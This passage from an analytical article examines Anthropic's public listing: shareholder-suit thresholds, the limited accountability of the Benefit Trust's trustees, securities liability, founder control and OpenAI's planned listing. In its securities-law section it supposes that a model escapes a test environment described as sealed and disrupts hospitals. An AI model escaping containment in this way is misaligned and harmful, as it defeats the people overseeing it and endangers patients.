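The trustees' own records are harder for shareholders to get, because the inspection right covers the company's books and the Trust is a separate body. A shareholder might see a letter from the trustees if the board had received it, but she could not demand the minutes of a meeting where the trustees decided not to send one.

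### A suit for $2 million

The listing also lowered the stake shareholders need to sue under section 367, which lets them enforce the balance that a public benefit corporation (PBC) must strike. Anthropic's shareholders previously needed 2% of its stock, worth $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and now need only $2 million of stock.

At the offer price of $83, that means 24,097 shares, and at the higher closing price on 20 November, 22,495. A thousand people with 25 shares each would have qualified together at the offer price.

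This changes who can act. A foundation worried about AI can buy $2 million of stock in an afternoon and keep it in case the directors do something indefensible. It could lose a good deal of money if the price fell, but much less than a long lawsuit would cost.

To sue on the company's behalf, the foundation must have owned its shares when the directors made the decision, so if it bought at the listing, it could not sue over a model that Anthropic released in September. The foundation must also either ask the board to sue or show that at least half the directors could not judge that request impartially. Directors whom the Trust elected will usually look independent of the founders, as the designers intended, but this also makes it harder for an outside shareholder to sue without first asking the board.

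The foundation would then have to properly allege a failure to balance. MPower's shareholders lost because they never did. Even if the foundation won, a judge might only order the directors to reconsider the decision. They could spend a day hearing from the safety staff, keep better minutes and reach the same conclusion.

The $2 million minimum does not apply to a suit over self-dealing, such as one claiming that Anthropic paid a founder far too much for a side business. Delaware's courts used to examine the fairness of a deal with a controlling shareholder unless both an independent committee and the outside shareholders had approved it. Since March 2025, proper approval by either one has been enough to protect most such deals, though not those that take the company private. At Anthropic, a committee of directors elected by the Trust could give that approval. The mission would probably not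 come up, because the dispute would be about the price.

Delaware does not allow its companies to force shareholders into private arbitration over directors' duties, though a company may require them to sue in Delaware. Any such case against Anthropic's directors could therefore be at least partly public.

### Why the trustees are hard to sue

Anthropic's directors must balance investors' interests with other people's, but the trustees are not directors, so this duty does not apply to them. If a judge found that the board had considered only its investors, the judgment would bind the board but leave the trustees in office. If a director elected by the trustees resigned in disgrace, the trustees would choose the replacement.

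The trustees have duties under the Trust's agreement, but as Morley and colleagues described the 2023 design, only the company and groups of stockholders with large, long-held stakes could enforce them. Someone with $2 million of Anthropic's stock owns less than one in every 700,000 shares and would probably not meet such a requirement.

She could instead argue that the Trust broke its duties as a controlling shareholder. In 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that a controlling shareholder who uses its votes to change how a company is run must not harm the company knowingly or through gross carelessness. The Trust counts as a controller under a 2025 Delaware law because it can choose most of the board. A judge might hear the case if the trustees knowingly elected a fraudster. But the 2025 law also bars damages against controllers for mere carelessness, which is nearly all that trustees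 would be accused of if they failed to ask about a dangerous model. No court appears to have applied these rules to a body like the Trust.

### Suing over misleading statements

Anthropic's directors probably face more risk from securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a false or misleading statement in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. If the statement mattered to investors, the company has few defences. To sue over later statements, investors have to show that the company knew they were false or was reckless about it.

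Suppose the prospectus had described Anthropic's test environments as sealed from the internet, and a model then escaped from one and disrupted several hospitals. If the share price fell from $83 to $60, a buyer could claim up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that the company showed had another cause. Lawyers bring such claims for thousands of investors at once and take a share of the proceeds, so they don't need a client who cares about the mission. This gives Anthropic a strong financial reason to describe its safety measures accurately.

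But the law compensates investors for losing money, and the truth about a dangerous model doesn't always lower the share price. In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report gave readers the impression that AI was speeding up the company's research less than the company privately estimated. If a listed company corrected a statement like that, investors might conclude that it was ahead of its rivals and bid the price up. Nobody would have lost money by relying on the original statement, however much it had misled the public about the danger. In the example of the escaped model, the hospitals would receive nothing from the investors' suit.

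Fear of such suits may also change how a company talks about its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in its filing both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic did warn buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which makes it harder for them to complain later that they weren't told. A clear statement of how much profit it might give up would protect the company in the same way and make it easier for the trustees to insist on caution.

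### Protection from investors, or from everyone

In the filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument for trusting them with so many votes is partly that, without this protection, an activist fund that thought the company too cautious could campaign to replace directors, or a bidder could buy the company and stop its safety research. Anthropic has long worried about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands, and neither a fund nor a bidder can now take control by buying Class A shares.

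The founders' pledges support this argument, because people who intend to give away most of their stock have less to gain from a reckless launch. Founder control has also not usually been bad for shareholders. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class did slightly worse. But this difference may arise because the most promising companies can persuade investors to accept fewer votes. The figures also don't measure whether the founders kept to a mission.

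The opposing argument is that the structure protects the founders from everyone. All seven hold senior jobs at Anthropic. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee the choice of board candidates. It exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic counts as one because the Trust elects most of its board. KSL reports that the company is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. The Trust's power is supposed to make the board more independent of management, but here it has given a manager a larger part in running the board.

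The pledges also weaken the founders' financial reason to govern well. If seven people own 2% of a company, they bear 2% of the losses their mistakes cause shareholders. Shareholders have worried about this at other companies where founders kept their votes for decades while selling their stock.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when commercial pressure and the mission conflict. If the trustees have filled all four of the Trust's board seats, those directors could outvote the founders' side of the board, stop a launch or dismiss the chief executive. Meta has no comparable group, and Mark Zuckerberg's votes decide every seat on its board. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that Anthropic's founders answer to nobody.

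The answer is much less certain with only three of the four seats filled. Under the pre-listing rules, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. In a dispute over a launch, three cautious directors could tie with the two Amodeis and one ally, then lose on the chief executive's deciding vote. The trustees could prevent this by filling the fourth seat, which had already been empty for months when loops urged them to fill it.

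The structure protects the mission from outside investors quite well. It protects the mission from the founders only if the trustees use their power promptly and employees would not help take that power away. That may be good enough if the founders are as well suited to the job as Anthropic believes, but a check on them is most useful if Anthropic is wrong about them.

### The trustees after the listing

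When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Trust had four members and one empty seat. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, used to help run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine once advised Senator John McCain. Ben Bernanke joined in June. Christopher Stubbs joined in October. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security.

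Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four made a career in AI safety, whereas OpenAI's Foundation now has Paul Christiano. But the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may be good at that. They can also ask Stubbs whether an experiment proves what the company claims. They would probably find it harder to tell when Anthropic's specialists had framed a technical question too favourably.

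Bilanz described the Trust as able to block important decisions, but according to Popular AI's account of the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management and can act only by giving advice and choosing directors. Both accounts can be true if the Trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. However, a director is free to disagree with the trustees, and replacing her takes time.

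In late October the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the Trust. Narasimhan's company has to prove to regulators that its drugs are safe before it can sell them, which is useful experience. But Anthropic has not promised any attorney general that this committee can halt a release, whereas OpenAI has made that promise about its Safety and Security Committee.

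Outsiders know more about the Trust's rules than they did before the listing, because Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus. They know much less about how the trustees behave than about the rules. As a PBC, Anthropic owes its shareholders a statement on its public benefit, which can hardly stay private now that anyone can be a shareholder. But Delaware law does not require the statement to cover what the trustees asked the company for, what the company refused them, or why a seat stayed empty.

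### OpenAI's planned listing

OpenAI may be the next to list. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes OpenAI's statement of 8 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential filing, had not decided on the timing, and that "it may be a while". OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus by early December, so outsiders cannot yet compare its plans with Anthropic's.

A listing by OpenAI would not by itself end the OpenAI Foundation's powers. The Foundation's Class N shares would still let it choose the whole board, however much ordinary stock OpenAI sold. Anthropic's Class N shares, by contrast, have no votes. Under the October 2025 conditions, Altman and his colleagues probably could not create a share like the Anthropic founders' unless the Foundation agreed.

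If OpenAI sold new stock, shareholders other than the Foundation would find it slightly easier to reach the two-thirds vote that removes directors. If the Foundation owns 25% of the company and votes against removal, the others need about 89% of the remaining shares. If OpenAI then sells enough new stock to make up a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake falls to 22.5%, and the others need about 86%. That would still be very hard to reach among thousands of scattered investors.

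The larger risk is that OpenAI will try to change the rules before it lists. One expert told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. A planned listing date would restore some of the leverage the attorneys general had then, though investors would press for a quick answer.

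Anthropic's listing makes that request harder to justify, because Anthropic raised more money than any company before it while a trust with no financial stake chose most of its board. OpenAI could reply that buyers would want a larger discount because its Foundation chooses every director, but it would need evidence. It would also have to tell buyers about California's lawsuit and the chance that a judge will order changes to how it tests its models.
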